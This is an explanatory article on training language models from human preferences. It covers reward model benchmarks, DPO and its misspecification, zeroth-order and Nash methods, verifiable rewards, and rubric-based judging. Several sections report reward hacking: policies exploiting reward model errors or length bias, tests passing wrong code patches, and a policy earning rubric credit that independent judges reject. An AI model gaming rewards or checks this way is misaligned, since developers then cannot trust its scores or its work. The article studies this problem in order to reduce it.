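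They found a similar trap in a real language model with 1.7 billion parameters, trained with GRPO to follow two instructions at once. When one instruction was much easier for the model at the start, giving half a point for each could lead it to learn only the easier one. Rewarding the model only when it followed both instructions could teach it both, but half points worked better in some other cases.

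An error in a response's reward is usually harmless if the response still scores below the policy's average, because training then makes that response less likely anyway. The exception is when the response is actually the best one. Errors on very rare responses also have little effect if training is short, but the proof fixes a training time, and the longer it is, the rarer the response must be. In Gans's example, strong optimisation raised a response's probability from 2% to 99.9%.

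Harmful errors include the familiar case in which a bad response gets the highest score and the policy learns to exploit the error. A bad response with a middling score can also do harm if it is common at the start of training and scores above the average, because the policy can get stuck on it, as it did on the mediocre response.

From this analysis, the team derived a measure called harm-aware accuracy. Each test prompt x has a preferred response y⁺ and one or more rejected responses yₖ⁻. The reward model passes if

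$$\max_k r(x,y_k^{-})\;<\;\max\{\,r(x,y^{+}),\;\bar r(x)\,\}$$

Under ordinary accuracy, the reward model is correct only if it scores the preferred response above every rejected one. Under harm-aware accuracy, it is also correct if every rejected response scores below the policy's average score, r̄(x), which the developer estimates by sampling from the policy. Suppose that average is 2.0, and the reward model gives the preferred response 1.2 and the only rejected one 1.5. This is an error under ordinary accuracy but not under harm-aware accuracy. If the rejected response scored 2.5, it would be an error under both.

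Shang and colleagues tested the measure by training four language models, with 1 to 3 billion parameters, against each of 13 reward models. They repeated every combination three times and compared each reward model's accuracy with the average gain in true reward. Harm-aware accuracy usually predicted the gain better than ordinary accuracy, but the rank correlation stayed below 0.4 for every version of accuracy they tried and was sometimes negative. Giving less weight to test responses that the policy would rarely write did not consistently improve the predictions.

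With 13 reward models, a correlation would have to reach about 0.56 to be statistically significant at the usual 5% level. The test therefore gives no good reason to rely on either measure, and it doesn't show how much better the new one is. But the new measure was also better with other prompts and with GRPO.

The main test again used ArmoRM as the ground truth. ArmoRM had the highest score in the original RewardBench results, but in the tests by Frick and colleagues it chose the correct answer only 61% of the time on average. A reward model that was better than ArmoRM at identifying correct answers could therefore look worse in this experiment. The team found similar trends with another reward model as the ground truth and with a GPT model as judge, so the weak correlation is probably not specific to ArmoRM.

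### Equal scores and opposite results

A generative reward model is a language model that writes out its judgement before choosing a response. In *R-Align*, Lai, Huang and colleagues (2026) compared two such models, Qwen3-14B and RRM-32B, which had almost the same accuracy on three benchmarks. They used each model to train the same 8-billion-parameter policy.

| Measure | Benchmark | Qwen3-14B | RRM-32B |
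|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | HelpSteer3 | 74.1% | 74.7% |
| Accuracy | RewardBench 2, as pairs | 87.9% | 88.5% |
| Accuracy | PPE human preferences | 65.2% | 65.1% |
| Right choice, wrong reason | HelpSteer3 | 40.0% | 59.0% |
| Right choice, wrong reason | RewardBench 2, as pairs | 20.1% | 36.7% |
| Right choice, wrong reason | PPE human preferences | 36.9% | 62.4% |

Reward rose steadily in both runs. The policy trained with Qwen3-14B kept improving on tests of general ability, science, coding and instruction following, while the one trained with RRM-32B collapsed.

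Lai and colleagues suspect the judges' reasoning is the cause. In one of their illustrations, a person has frozen during a presentation and wants advice. The judge correctly prefers the kinder reply, but gives that reply's bulleted list as the reason. A policy trained by such a judge could learn to write more lists instead of kinder replies. The lower half of the table gives the share of correct choices for which the judge's reason did not match a reference explanation.

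Two runs cannot establish the cause, since the judges also differ in size and training. A judge's written reason may not be what determined its choice. Gemini 3 Pro both wrote the reference explanations and decided whether the judges' reasons matched them, although the team checked its decisions against those of human annotators.

The team got better evidence by training two judges from Qwen3-14B. One earned reward for any correct choice, while the other also had to give a matching reason. On HelpSteer3, their accuracy was nearly the same, at 75.5% and 76.3%, but the first gave a wrong reason for 46.9% of its correct choices and the second for 29.2%. The team reports that judges trained to give matching reasons also produced better policies.

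*Nemotron-Cascade* (2025), a report on training a family of reasoning models, also found that for ordinary reward models, a higher RewardBench score did not necessarily lead to better results on the chat test ArenaHard. How easily the policy could exploit the reward model mattered more. A policy trained with a 7-billion-parameter reward model raised its reward by writing longer responses, while response length stayed much more stable with a 72-billion-parameter reward model.

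Frick and colleagues trained the same language model with different reward models and had people judge the resulting models on Chatbot Arena. Among the top reward models, those with higher RewardBench scores tended to produce worse policies. The comparison left out weak reward models, so it does not show that low accuracy is good.

### Why the studies disagree

| Study | Use of the reward model | Reward models compared | Correlation of accuracy with results |
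|---|---|---|---|
| Malik and colleagues | best-of-16 sampling | 113, from weak to strong | 0.87 |
| Wen and colleagues | best-of-n sampling | 10, with different label noise | 0.75 |
| Wen and colleagues | PPO | 10, with different label noise | 0.61 |
| Shang and colleagues | policy gradient | 13 existing models | below 0.4 |
| *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* | policy gradient | 6, one of them squeezed | −0.28 |

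The figures are not strictly comparable, because some are rank correlations and others are linear correlations. Comparing the experiments still explains most of the differences.

Reward model benchmarks test the order of the scores. Best-of-n sampling uses only that order, so a perfectly accurate reward model is always the best choice for it, even if the scores are close together. Policy training also depends on the gaps between scores, and it causes distribution shift as the policy's responses change.

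The choice of reward models also matters. Wen and colleagues used reward models that shared a base model and differed mainly in label noise. Label noise also shrinks the gaps between scores, so the more accurate reward models probably had higher reward variance. Existing reward models differ in many ways, and accuracy measures only one of them, so a benchmark can identify a bad reward model more reliably than it can rank several good ones.

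The length of training can also change which reward model looks best. Early on, large gaps between scores speed up progress even if some of the rankings are wrong. Over a longer run, the policy has more time to exploit those errors, so accuracy matters more.

A developer can allow for some of this by running a short trial with the actual policy and training method, as long as the trial isn't so short that it favours fast but inaccurate reward models. Malik and colleagues recommend using the training data and settings of the top reward model on a leaderboard to build one that fits the developer's own training setup, rather than simply downloading the top model.

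## Can a policy learn from comparisons without a reward model?

A reward model's test scores only weakly predict how well it will train a policy, so a developer may prefer to do without a reward model. Several methods train the policy directly on comparisons, and DPO is the best known.

### How DPO removes the reward model

DPO starts from the same KL-penalised objective as ordinary RLHF. Written out in full, the optimal policy for a reward r is

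$$\pi^{*}(y\mid x)=\frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{\,r(x,y)/\beta}$$

Z(x) is the sum of the weights of all possible responses to prompt x, and dividing by it makes the probabilities add up to one. Nobody can calculate Z(x) for a language model, because that would mean scoring every text the model could write. *Direct Preference Optimization* avoids the calculation by solving the formula for the reward:

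$$r(x,y)=\beta\log\frac{\pi^{*}(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)}+\beta\log Z(x)$$

Two responses to the same prompt share the last term, and the Bradley-Terry model uses only the difference between their rewards, so Z(x) cancels. Putting the remaining terms into the usual loss for a reward model gives a loss for the policy itself:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}}(\theta)=-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\log\sigma\!\left(\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_i^{w}\mid x_i)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_i^{w}\mid x_i)}-\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_i^{l}\mid x_i)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_i^{l}\mid x_i)}\right)$$

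The quantity β log(π_θ/π_ref) is the policy's implicit reward for a response. It is positive if training has made the response more probable and negative if less probable. Each training step raises the probability of the preferred response relative to the rejected one, and the step is larger when the implicit reward ranks the rejected response higher. The method's inventors found that the language model could degenerate without this weighting.

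Suppose β is 0.1, and training has doubled the probability of the preferred response and halved that of the rejected one. The implicit rewards then differ by 0.1 × log 4, or about 0.14, which predicts that 53% of people prefer the first response. For the prediction to reach 75%, training would have to multiply the odds of the preferred response over the rejected one by 3¹⁰, or about 59,000.

The DPO loss depends only on how much the probability of the preferred response has changed relative to that of the rejected one. The loss is the same whether the preferred response doubles in probability and the rejected one halves, or the preferred response falls to half its original probability and the rejected one to an eighth. In the second case, both responses become less likely and the policy moves towards responses that nobody compared. *Why DPO Is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It* (Gopalan,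 Ray Chowdhury and Banerjee, 2025) cites several earlier studies of this effect.

DPO removes the need to fit or store a reward model, generate responses during training, or tune a reinforcement learning algorithm. Most of the memory it saves over PPO comes from having no value model. DPO does not reduce the number of human labels needed.

DPO also keeps the Bradley-Terry model, so it still assumes that one score per response explains everyone's choices. Its basic form uses a fixed set of comparisons, so distribution shift remains a problem. The derivation requires that the network can represent the optimal policy, which would be certain only if it could represent every distribution over responses.

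### How DPO can make a policy worse

A real language model has far fewer parameters than there are possible responses, so changing the probability of one response also changes others. Gopalan and colleagues illustrate the problem this can cause with three responses and a policy that has a single parameter, θ. The policy gives the responses weights of e^θ, e^(−θ) and 1, and divides each by their total. It starts at θ = 0, where all three are equally likely, and any change in θ that makes the first response more likely makes the second less likely.

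The true rewards are 2, 3 and 1, so the second response is best. Raters follow the Bradley-Terry model exactly, and the developer has unlimited labels on every pair, but nearly all the labels compare the first response with the third. Raters prefer the first in 73% of these comparisons. To match that rate, DPO has to give the first response a higher implicit reward than the third. It can only do this by raising θ, which makes the best response less likely.

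The original proof covers policies that stay close to their starting point. The effect is easier to see with β set to 1.

| Policy | First response | Second response | Third response | Average true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting policy | 33% | 33% | 33% | 2.00 |
| DPO, nearly all labels on first and third | 67% | 9% | 24% | 1.85 |
| DPO, nearly all labels on first and second | 19% | 51% | 31% | 2.20 |
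| KL-penalised training on the true reward | 9% | 66% | 25% | 2.42 |

DPO also improves the policy, to about 2.17, when each pair has the same number of labels. It makes the policy worse when comparisons of the first and third responses are more than about 3.6 times as common as comparisons of each other pair. The raters agree with one another throughout, so this sensitivity to the mix of pairs is separate from the sensitivity that disagreement causes.

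Training on an accurate reward cannot lower the average in this way. The starting policy has a KL penalty of zero, so the policy that maximises reward minus penalty must have at least as much reward as the starting policy. But this guarantee holds for a two-stage method only if its reward model can score the three responses independently. A reward model limited to scores of a, −a and 0 would learn a = 1 from the same lopsided labels, and training on it would produce the same bad policy as DPO.

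Gopalan and colleagues propose a fix called AuxDPO, which adds an adjustable correction to the implicit reward of each response in the dataset. A penalty restricts the corrections to patterns that would not change the policy when it is near its starting point. In the example, rewards of 1, 2 and 0 are equivalent to the true ones. They split into −0.5, 0.5 and 0, which the policy can express, and a correction of 1.5, 1.5 and 0, which it cannot. The correction accounts for the part that had caused DPO's error, so θ moves in the right direction.

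Before training with DPO or AuxDPO, an 8-billion-parameter Llama model answered 25.4% of questions correctly on MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test of academic knowledge. After training on a general preference dataset, DPO reached 27.1% and AuxDPO 39.3%. After training on part of the test's material, DPO reached 46.6% and AuxDPO 52.0%. These results fit the theory, but the experiments did not include two-stage RLHF, and two other variants of DPO also beat the original DPO.

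### Estimating the slope from human choices

In Zhang and Ying's algorithm, people judge whether a small change to the policy improves it, and their answer determines the next step. The algorithm doesn't use the formula for the optimal policy. It is a zeroth-order method, which estimates a slope from a function's values without calculating derivatives.

Each update starts with a random direction v in the space of the policy's d parameters. The algorithm moves the parameters a distance μ in that direction to make a perturbed policy, then generates N pairs of attempts at the task, one from each policy. M people judge each pair. If a share p of them prefers the perturbed policy's attempt, inverting the Bradley-Terry formula gives the difference in reward:

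$$\sigma^{-1}(p)=\log\frac{p}{1-p}$$

A share of 55%, for example, implies a difference of 0.20. The average over the N pairs estimates how much better the perturbed policy is, and the estimated gradient is

$$\hat g=\frac{d}{\mu}\left(\frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N}\sigma^{-1}(p_n)\right)v$$

Dividing by μ turns the difference into a slope. The factor d makes up for testing only one direction out of d. The policy then moves along ĝ, which is backwards along v if people preferred the unperturbed version.

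Many people have to judge the same pair because the inversion is not linear. Suppose half of the pairs have a true difference of 3 and the other half −1, for an average of 1. People prefer the perturbed policy's attempt 95% of the time in the first half and 27% in the second, or 61% overall. Converting that overall rate gives 0.45, less than half of the true average, so the algorithm must estimate and convert a rate for each pair before averaging.

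With H steps in each attempt and T updates, Zhang and Ying prove that

$$\mathbb{E}\,\|\nabla V\|^{2}\;\le\;C\left[\,d\,\frac{H}{T}+d^{2}\sqrt{\frac{\log M}{M}}+H\sqrt{\frac{d^{3}}{N}}\,\right]$$

V is the policy's expected reward, C is a constant, and the left-hand side is the average squared slope at a randomly chosen update. The first term falls with more updates, the second with more judgements per pair, and the third with more pairs. A small slope means no small change to the policy would help much, but the policy may still be far from the best one, because the slope is also zero at a local peak.

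For a policy with 1,000 parameters, the second term is 10⁶/√M, ignoring the logarithm and the constant C. It falls to 1 only when M, the number of judgements of a single pair, reaches a trillion (10¹²). By the same calculation, reducing the third term to 1 takes about 10⁹ × H² pairs per update.

But the bound is an upper limit on the error, and the algorithm can do far better. Zhang and Ying tested it on a policy with 100 parameters and 1,000 simulated judgements per pair. The policy learned well, even though the bound's second term is more than 300 at those settings. The bound proves that the number of labels needed grows no faster than a power of d, but it doesn't give a useful estimate of that number for a language model.

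The zeroth-order method covers problems that DPO's derivation does not. When a language model writes a response, each new word extends the text, so the outcome of an action is certain. A robot in a gust of wind faces random outcomes, as does a chatbot waiting for a user's next message, and the link between DPO's loss and the best policy no longer holds in those cases. The zeroth-order method still works there, as well as with continuous actions and with rewards that depend on a whole attempt. It also allows formulas other than the logistic curve for how people choose. However, the developer must know which formula people follow, and the method still assumes that every attempt has one true reward.

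The test environment was a grid of 25 squares with random rewards, in which the agent moved in the opposite direction to its choice 40% of the time. Under Bradley-Terry choices, the final policies had these average returns, each with a margin of 0.09:

| Method | Average return |
|---|---|
| Zeroth-order policy gradient | 1.94 |
| Version that perturbs a few parameters at a time | 1.91 |
| Reward model and PPO | 1.80 |
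| Online DPO | 1.71 |
| DPO | −4.13 |

The algorithm's lead over PPO is small. It collected 1,000 pairs between updates and had 1,000 simulated experts judge each one, for a total of a million judgements per update. Zhang and Ying acknowledge that the number of queries may limit the algorithm's practical use.

### Replacing the score with a contest

The methods so far still assume that every response has a score. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) points to theoretical work that drops this assumption because preferences can form cycles. *Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (Munos, Valko and colleagues, 2023) replaces the reward model with a preference model, which takes two responses together and estimates the chance that a random rater prefers the first.

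Two policies play a game in which the goal is to write responses that beat the other policy's. At a Nash equilibrium, neither policy can do better by changing while the other stays fixed. Without a KL penalty, the equilibrium policy wins on average at least half of its comparisons against any rival. *Structure from Strategic Interaction & Uncertainty* (2026) notes that the game has exactly one equilibrium when the penalty is included.

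In the earlier example, 60% of raters rank three responses A, B, C and 40% rank them B, C, A. The best Bradley-Terry fit puts B first. Nash learning without a penalty always chooses A, because A beats each rival 60% of the time. With an accurate preference model, it would choose A whatever mix of pairs the developer had labelled. If instead A beat B, B beat C and C beat A, all by the same margin, the equilibrium policy would produce each response a third of the time.

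*Human Alignment of Large Language Models through Online Preference Optimisation* (2024) gives another reason for the approach, which is that the resulting policy may depend less on the responses in the original dataset. But the preference model is also a network trained on comparisons, so it can have the same biases and trouble with distribution shift as a reward model. Nash learning also treats a 60% majority as decisive, even if the other 40% care much more about the result.

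### When each method has the advantage

*Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning* (Shi, Song and colleagues, 2026) compares two-stage RLHF with DPO when labels are unlimited and training finds the best solution available to each. It assumes that people's choices follow the Bradley-Terry model with one true reward. How the methods compare depends on what the reward and policy networks can represent.

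| Can the reward model represent the true reward? | Can the policy represent the best policy? | Better method |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | equal |
| Yes | No | RLHF, or equal |
| No | Yes | DPO, or equal |
| No | No | either one |

The example with three responses belongs in the second row. RLHF learns the correct scores and then finds the best policy the network can express, while DPO can distort the scores to fit what the policy can express. DPO can still do worse than RLHF even if it collects fresh comparisons during training. In the third row, DPO benefits from avoiding the error that a reward model would introduce. If neither network is adequate but both can express exactly the same rewards, the two methods give equally good policies, and DPO with fresh comparisons can outperform both.

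Shi and colleagues expect the policy to fall short more often than the reward model because its task is harder. A reward model only has to score a finished text, while a policy has to give the right probability to each word as it writes, and the value of an early word depends on how the reference policy would continue. For example, starting a proof by induction is a good choice only if the policy is likely to complete the induction correctly. Under DPO, the network has to learn all of this from the comparisons.

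The extra complexity can also raise the number of labels needed. Shi and colleagues construct a task in which a response has two words and the reward for the first depends on only k of d features. Such a reward is called sparse. The reward model can exploit this, but DPO's target mixes the reward with predictions about the second word, which may involve all d features. For n comparisons, the average squared errors in the learned reward differences scale as

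$$\text{reward model: } \frac{k\log d}{n},\qquad\qquad \text{DPO: } \frac{d}{n}$$

With 10 relevant features out of 1,000, k log d is about 69. If the hidden constants were equal, DPO would need about 14 times as many comparisons for the same error.

That advantage requires an estimator that limits how many features it uses, which ordinary reward model training does not do. Finding the best small set of features can also take too much computation. The paper's faster estimator has an error bound of √(k log d/n). The proof that DPO cannot do better than d/n applies only when n is at least roughly d², or a million in this example. At that size, the faster estimator's bound is about 0.008, compared with 0.001 for DPO, so the theory shows no advantage for the faster estimator. The proof also fixes the weights for the second word at their correct values.

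Small experiments gave the general idea some support. The team trained a GPT-2 model with 774 million parameters on 1,000 to 9,000 comparisons, both as a separate reward model and with DPO. With small datasets, the separate reward model learned more than DPO did about which response was better and which was safer. In policy training, RLHF did better than DPO with fresh comparisons when the team froze half of the policy's layers, and worse when they froze most of the reward model.

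### Is judging easier to learn than writing?

Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2025) point out in *All Roads Lead to Likelihood* that a reward model contains no information about human preferences beyond the labels used to fit it, and that generating new responses adds no human judgements. They prove that if the reward model and the policy can express the same rewards, and training is perfect, two-stage RLHF and DPO end with the same policy. Yet in practice, two-stage methods usually perform better.

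To find out why, they trained Pythia language models to summarise text, using the DPO loss for both methods. The offline version learned from the original human comparisons. For the online version, they fitted a reward model to the same comparisons, starting from the same network. The policy then wrote 25 summaries for each prompt, the reward model ranked them, and the policy trained on the best and worst. Both versions took the same number of training steps. As judged by GPT-4o, the online version's win rate was 10 to 12 percentage points higher, and the gap stayed about the same when they used less of the data.

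Several explanations did not fit the results. Both versions used the same penalty for drifting, so the penalty could not account for the gap. Extra practice did not seem to be the reason either, because nearly tripling the number of prompts in online training barely helped. The gain persisted when all the comparisons came from one policy, so it did not depend on the reward model having seen a wider range of text.

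Swamy and colleagues favour the explanation that judging a summary is simpler than writing one. Similarly, someone judging routes through a maze only has to recognise one that reaches the exit without crossing a wall, while an agent walking the maze needs the right direction at every junction. If networks learn simpler functions from fewer examples, a reward model can get close to the right answer with less data than a policy needs. Reinforcement learning then only has to search among policies that are best for some simple reward.

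In one experiment, a reward model much smaller than the policy was almost as good at picking the best of n summaries as one the same size as the policy, and a much larger one was no better.

If this explanation is right, the online advantage should also disappear when judging is as hard as writing. One test used two-word summaries, which are much simpler to write, and a round of online training improved on offline DPO by about one percentage point at most. Another test used ROUGE-L as the reward, which measures how much of a hidden reference summary appears in the response in the right order. Judging by that standard requires knowing the reference, and anyone who knew it could copy it. Online training brought no improvement in this test.

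Both results match the prediction, but they have other possible causes. Two-word summaries leave little room for any improvement. With ROUGE-L, the reward model does not have access to the reference and may have learned the reward badly, in which case its rankings would not help any policy. Swamy and colleagues present their explanation as the one with the least evidence against it. They also expect the gap to vanish with unlimited data, since the policy could then learn everything directly from the comparisons.

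### The reward model or the fresh responses?

Many comparisons of PPO with DPO change several things at once. PPO uses a reward model, trains on fresh responses from the current policy, and has a different optimisation algorithm. *Direct Preference Optimization* reported that DPO matched or beat PPO in the original tests, which used models of up to 6 billion parameters. Shi and colleagues suggest that a weak reward model explains one of these wins. They also cite experiments by Ivison and colleagues (2024) on Tulu 2 models, in which RLHF could beat DPO when it had a good reward model. The difference isn't always large, and in the RewardBench 2 experiments PPO with a suitable reward model ended close to DPO.

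More controlled experiments help to separate the effects.

| Experiment | What stayed the same | What differed | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Swamy and colleagues, best-of-n sampling | the responses and the training labels | a separate reward model or DPO's implicit reward ranked the responses | the separate reward model did better |
| Swamy and colleagues, labels replaced | responses from the starting policy | GPT-4o or a reward model supplied the labels | about equal |
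| Swamy and colleagues, second round | a policy already trained with DPO | whether it then trained on its own new responses, ranked by a reward model | the extra round helped |
| Asghari and colleagues | fresh responses and fresh labels | whether a reward model guided the policy | the reward model did better |

Both methods in the first row ranked the same summaries, so the difference between them comes from the reward model. DPO's implicit reward was also less accurate on held-out human comparisons. Part of the deficit came from measuring rewards relative to the reference policy, and part from computing the score from the probabilities of individual words.

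The next two rows suggest that fresh responses help once the policy has changed. New responses from the starting policy brought no gain, since the original comparisons already covered responses of that kind. Responses from the changed policy were useful, and the reward model could rank them without more human labels. In the grid test by Zhang and Ying, fresh comparisons made an even larger difference, raising DPO's return from −4.13 to 1.71. PPO with the reward model reached 1.80, too close to online DPO's 1.71 to distinguish given the margins of error.

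Asghari and colleagues at DeepMind, who also ran the active-selection experiment, tested direct methods in their most favourable case, where new labels arrive throughout training. Their best version without a reward model did somewhat better than offline RLHF but was not competitive with online RLHF that used a reward model.

One possible reason is that a direct method can learn only from the pair of responses that a rater has compared. With a reward model, the DeepMind policy also trained on the highest- and lowest-scoring of its 16 responses to the same prompt, and on two more pairs from a prompt that no rater saw. One label could therefore support training on up to four pairs.

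The comparison is limited because the team plotted only the best result from the direct versions and did not aim to give enough detail for others to repeat the work. The simulated rater was itself a reward model, which probably made it easier for another reward model to imitate.

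## Do automatic checks, model judges and rubrics remove the problem?

DPO and other direct methods do without a reward model, but they still learn from human comparisons. A developer can instead keep the reward and get it from another source. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), a program compares a final answer with a known one or runs tests on code. For tasks that no program can judge, the developer can use a generative reward model or a rubric, which is a list of criteria for a good answer that a language model checks one by one.

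### What developers report using

JetBrains used only programs to check answers when it trained its Mellum 2 models with reinforcement learning. According to *Mellum2 Technical Report* (2026), every training prompt had an unambiguous check, so the team did not need a reward model, whose noise could have dominated the updates. This works only for prompts that a program can check, which excludes requests such as a letter of condolence.

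In *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), rules and test cases supply the reward for tasks that are easy to verify, and a generative reward model guided by rubrics supplies it for the rest. DeepSeek has stopped using conventional reward models, which output a single score and, it says, need extensive human annotation. The policy itself acts as the judge, and reinforcement learning trains both its judging and its writing. DeepSeek reports robust scores from a small, varied set of human annotations, but its explanation doesn't compare this approach with a conventional reward model. A policy that judges its own work may also overlook the mistakes it tends to make.

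Nvidia has used both automatic checks and a learned judge to train its Nemotron models. *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025) describes an RLHF stage with a generative reward model, and cites earlier studies in which such models generalised better than Bradley-Terry models and were harder to exploit. In *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026), the smaller Lightning model goes through only supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) after pretraining.

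The term "verifiable" can be misleading. *Nemotron 3 Super* (2026) lists 21 environments for verifiable rewards, including safety and chat, and *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026) also includes office work. Most conversations have no answer key, so the label alone doesn't show how a developer calculates the reward. Even mathematics sometimes needs a judge. In *An Open Recipe for IMO Gold* (2026), Nvidia trained a model to write proofs for 9,597 problems, and GPT-5.5 judged its proofs on the evaluation set.

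Lai and colleagues, many of whom work at the Chinese developer StepFun, still call RLHF "indispensable" for subjective tasks. Developers that publish fewer details may work differently.

### What a program can check

Checking answers with a program requires no human comparisons and no assumption about how people choose. The program also scores the same answer the same way however much the policy has changed. Someone must still supply the problems and their answers or tests.

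A pass-or-fail reward gives little training signal when a task is too hard or too easy. Under GRPO, if all 16 attempts at a problem fail, or all 16 succeed, each reward equals the group's average and the policy learns nothing from them. For Nemotron 3 Super, Nvidia dropped prompts that the starting model consistently answered correctly.

An automatic check can also pass a wrong answer. Suppose the task is to write a function that identifies leap years, and the tests cover only 2023 and 2024. A function that checks whether the year is divisible by four passes both tests, although it wrongly counts 1900 as a leap year. The test score is then a proxy, as a reward model's score is.

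*Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments* (Rajan, 2026) measured how often this happens. A language model wrote patches (code changes) for 49 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software issues used mainly for evaluation. Rajan took the patches that passed the tests, ran each one and the reference fix on additional inputs, and counted the tasks where the two behaved differently.

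| Model that proposed the patches | Tasks whose tests accepted a patch that behaved differently | Tasks where the difference affected a case described in the issue |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 22.4% | 8.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 57.8% | 21.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5, without seeing the reference fix | 32.0% | 10.2% |

The rate depends on the model as well as the tests. In the first two rows, the model saw the beginning of the reference fix, which a policy in training would not see. Different behaviour can still be correct, because an issue can have several valid fixes. The last column is therefore the stricter measure.

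Rajan also examined data that developers had used for training. One public set contains 5,016 records of coding work, all kept because the final patch passed the tests. Of 873 patches that differed from the reference fix, 19.4% behaved differently from it on a case described in the issue. A language model reviewed these and judged 6.9% of the 873 to be wrong fixes. Other model reviews gave estimates between 6.4% and 10.5%. The rate was 5.4% in a second training set and 2.3% in a third, and no person labelled these cases.

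Tests can also reject correct solutions. Rajan cites an OpenAI audit that found this problem in the tests for at least 59.4% of 138 hard SWE-bench Verified tasks.

Asking a language model to write better tests introduces new errors. In one of Rajan's repair runs, 61.9% of the new tests with a clear result failed on the reference fix. A model judge then predicted whether each new test would block a known wrong patch. Running the code could check 61 of its positive predictions, and 30 of those were wrong. Running every new test on both the reference fix and the wrong patch removes such mistakes. With this check, Rajan produced working tests for 290 of 324 wrong patches in the first training set.

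These rates don't measure how much harm imperfect tests do. Rajan makes no claim about the tests' effect on training, and cites a preregistered experiment on short Python problems in which leaky tests changed results on new problems by only 0.20 points.

When a problem has one known answer, checking it with a program removes nearly all of the difficulty of learning a reward, although a correct answer can still come from faulty reasoning. For code, a smaller difficulty remains because the tests may not cover every case. A developer can find a specific gap by running the code and close it with another test, but an error inside a reward model is much harder to find and fix.

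### Judges that write out their reasons

Nvidia trained the judge for Nemotron 3 Nano from a Qwen3 reasoning model with 235 billion parameters, using reinforcement learning to reward good verdicts. The judge receives a conversation and two possible replies, reasons about their strengths and weaknesses, and gives each reply a helpfulness score and the pair a ranking score. Much of the training data came from human preferences, including votes from Chatbot Arena, so the judge can still learn those voters' biases.

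Writing out a judgement also takes more computation than producing one number, because the judge generates its reasoning word by word. A judge that compares two replies at a time would need 120 comparisons to cover every pair among 16 replies, so a developer has to choose which pairs to compare.

Nvidia reports that the judge's accuracy on two public benchmarks and an internal test rose steadily during training. However, benchmark accuracy only weakly predicts how well a judge works for training a policy, and a judge can make the right choice for the wrong reason.

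### Marking against a rubric

A rubric replaces the overall verdict with a series of narrower questions. A language model, called the verifier, decides whether the response meets each criterion, and a formula combines the decisions:

$$R=\frac{\sum_{w_k>0}w_k\,g_k+\sum_{w_k<0}|w_k|\,(1-g_k)}{\sum_k|w_k|}$$

Here w_k is the weight of criterion k, and g_k is 1 if the verifier decides that the response meets the criterion and 0 otherwise. Criteria with negative weights describe faults, so a response earns credit for avoiding them.

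Suppose a rubric for treating a minor burn gives 5 points for advising cool running water, 3 for explaining when to see a doctor, and −2 for recommending ice. Totals can range from −2 to 8 and are rescaled to between 0 and 1. A response that recommends water but mentions neither doctors nor ice earns 5 points, or 0.7 after rescaling. If the verifier wrongly marks the doctor criterion as met, the score rises to 1. A false claim about antibiotics wouldn't change the score, because the rubric has no criterion for it.

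In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues at Scale AI (2026) studied both kinds of error. They trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model with GRPO on about 12,500 medical prompts or 19,800 science prompts, each with its own rubric. The training verifier was either GPT-4o-mini or GPT-OSS-120B, which is stronger but much more expensive to run. A panel of GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6, which took no part in training, scored the same responses with the same rubrics.

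On responses from the untrained policy, GPT-4o-mini agreed with the panel's majority on 83% of medical criteria and 76% of science criteria. GPT-OSS-120B agreed on 92% of each.

When GPT-4o-mini was the training verifier, the training score kept rising almost to the end. The panel's score for the medical policy rose from 0.25 to 0.38 and then fell to 0.36, and its score for the science policy rose from 0.30 to 0.36 and ended at 0.35. When GPT-OSS-120B was the verifier, the training score and the panel's score stayed close together.

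The team also checked the policy every 25 training steps and identified the criteria on which it had just started to earn credit. The table shows what share of this new credit all three panel judges rejected, by rubric weight.

| Subject | GPT-4o-mini, first check to last | GPT-OSS-120B, range during training |
|---|---|---|
| Medicine | 39% to 65% | 15–21% |
| Science | 63% to 75% | 19–28% |

In medicine, therefore, most of the credit that the policy learned to earn from GPT-4o-mini late in training was credit that no panel judge would have given. The rejected share also rose by about 25 percentage points when the team repeated this run with policies of 14 and 32 billion parameters. With GPT-OSS-120B, the rejected share had no upward trend.

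The verifiers usually made one of three mistakes: giving full credit when a response met only part of a criterion, treating an unstated point as if the response had stated it, or accepting a related point in place of the required one. GPT-OSS-120B made about a seventh as many mistakes as GPT-4o-mini, with nearly the same proportion of each type.

Results were similar on HealthBench, an outside test that scores answers to medical questions against rubrics written by doctors. The policy trained with GPT-4o-mini improved from 0.214 to 0.293 by step 200, then fell to 0.277 by step 450, losing about a fifth of its gain. The policy trained with GPT-OSS-120B reached 0.319 and ended at 0.316.

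The panel is also an imperfect standard. On a 100-point measure of agreement with medical and science experts, its members scored between 79 and 81. GPT-OSS-120B scored 80, so some of the credit that the panel rejected in its runs may have been correct. GPT-4o-mini scored 76 in medicine and 75 in science. The team ran each setting only once, so the variation between runs is unknown.

A developer without a panel could use the policy to decide when to stop training. Mahmoud and colleagues put the rubric in the policy's prompt, had it write responses, and measured how much less likely those responses were without the rubric. This gap shrinks as the policy learns to follow the rubric without seeing it. In every run, the gap was smallest within 100 steps of the panel score's peak. A developer can use the gap to detect when the policy stops learning the rubric, but not to check whether the rubric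 describes a good answer.

### What the rubric leaves out

Even a verifier that applies a rubric correctly can reward a worse answer. Mahmoud and colleagues compared the medical policy trained with GPT-OSS-120B with the original model. The panel of judges preferred the trained policy on 85.8% of prompts when it used the rubrics, but preferred the original model on 78.4% when it didn't. The table gives the panel's average ratings without the rubrics, on a scale from 1 to 7.

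| Quality | Original model | Trained policy |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 |
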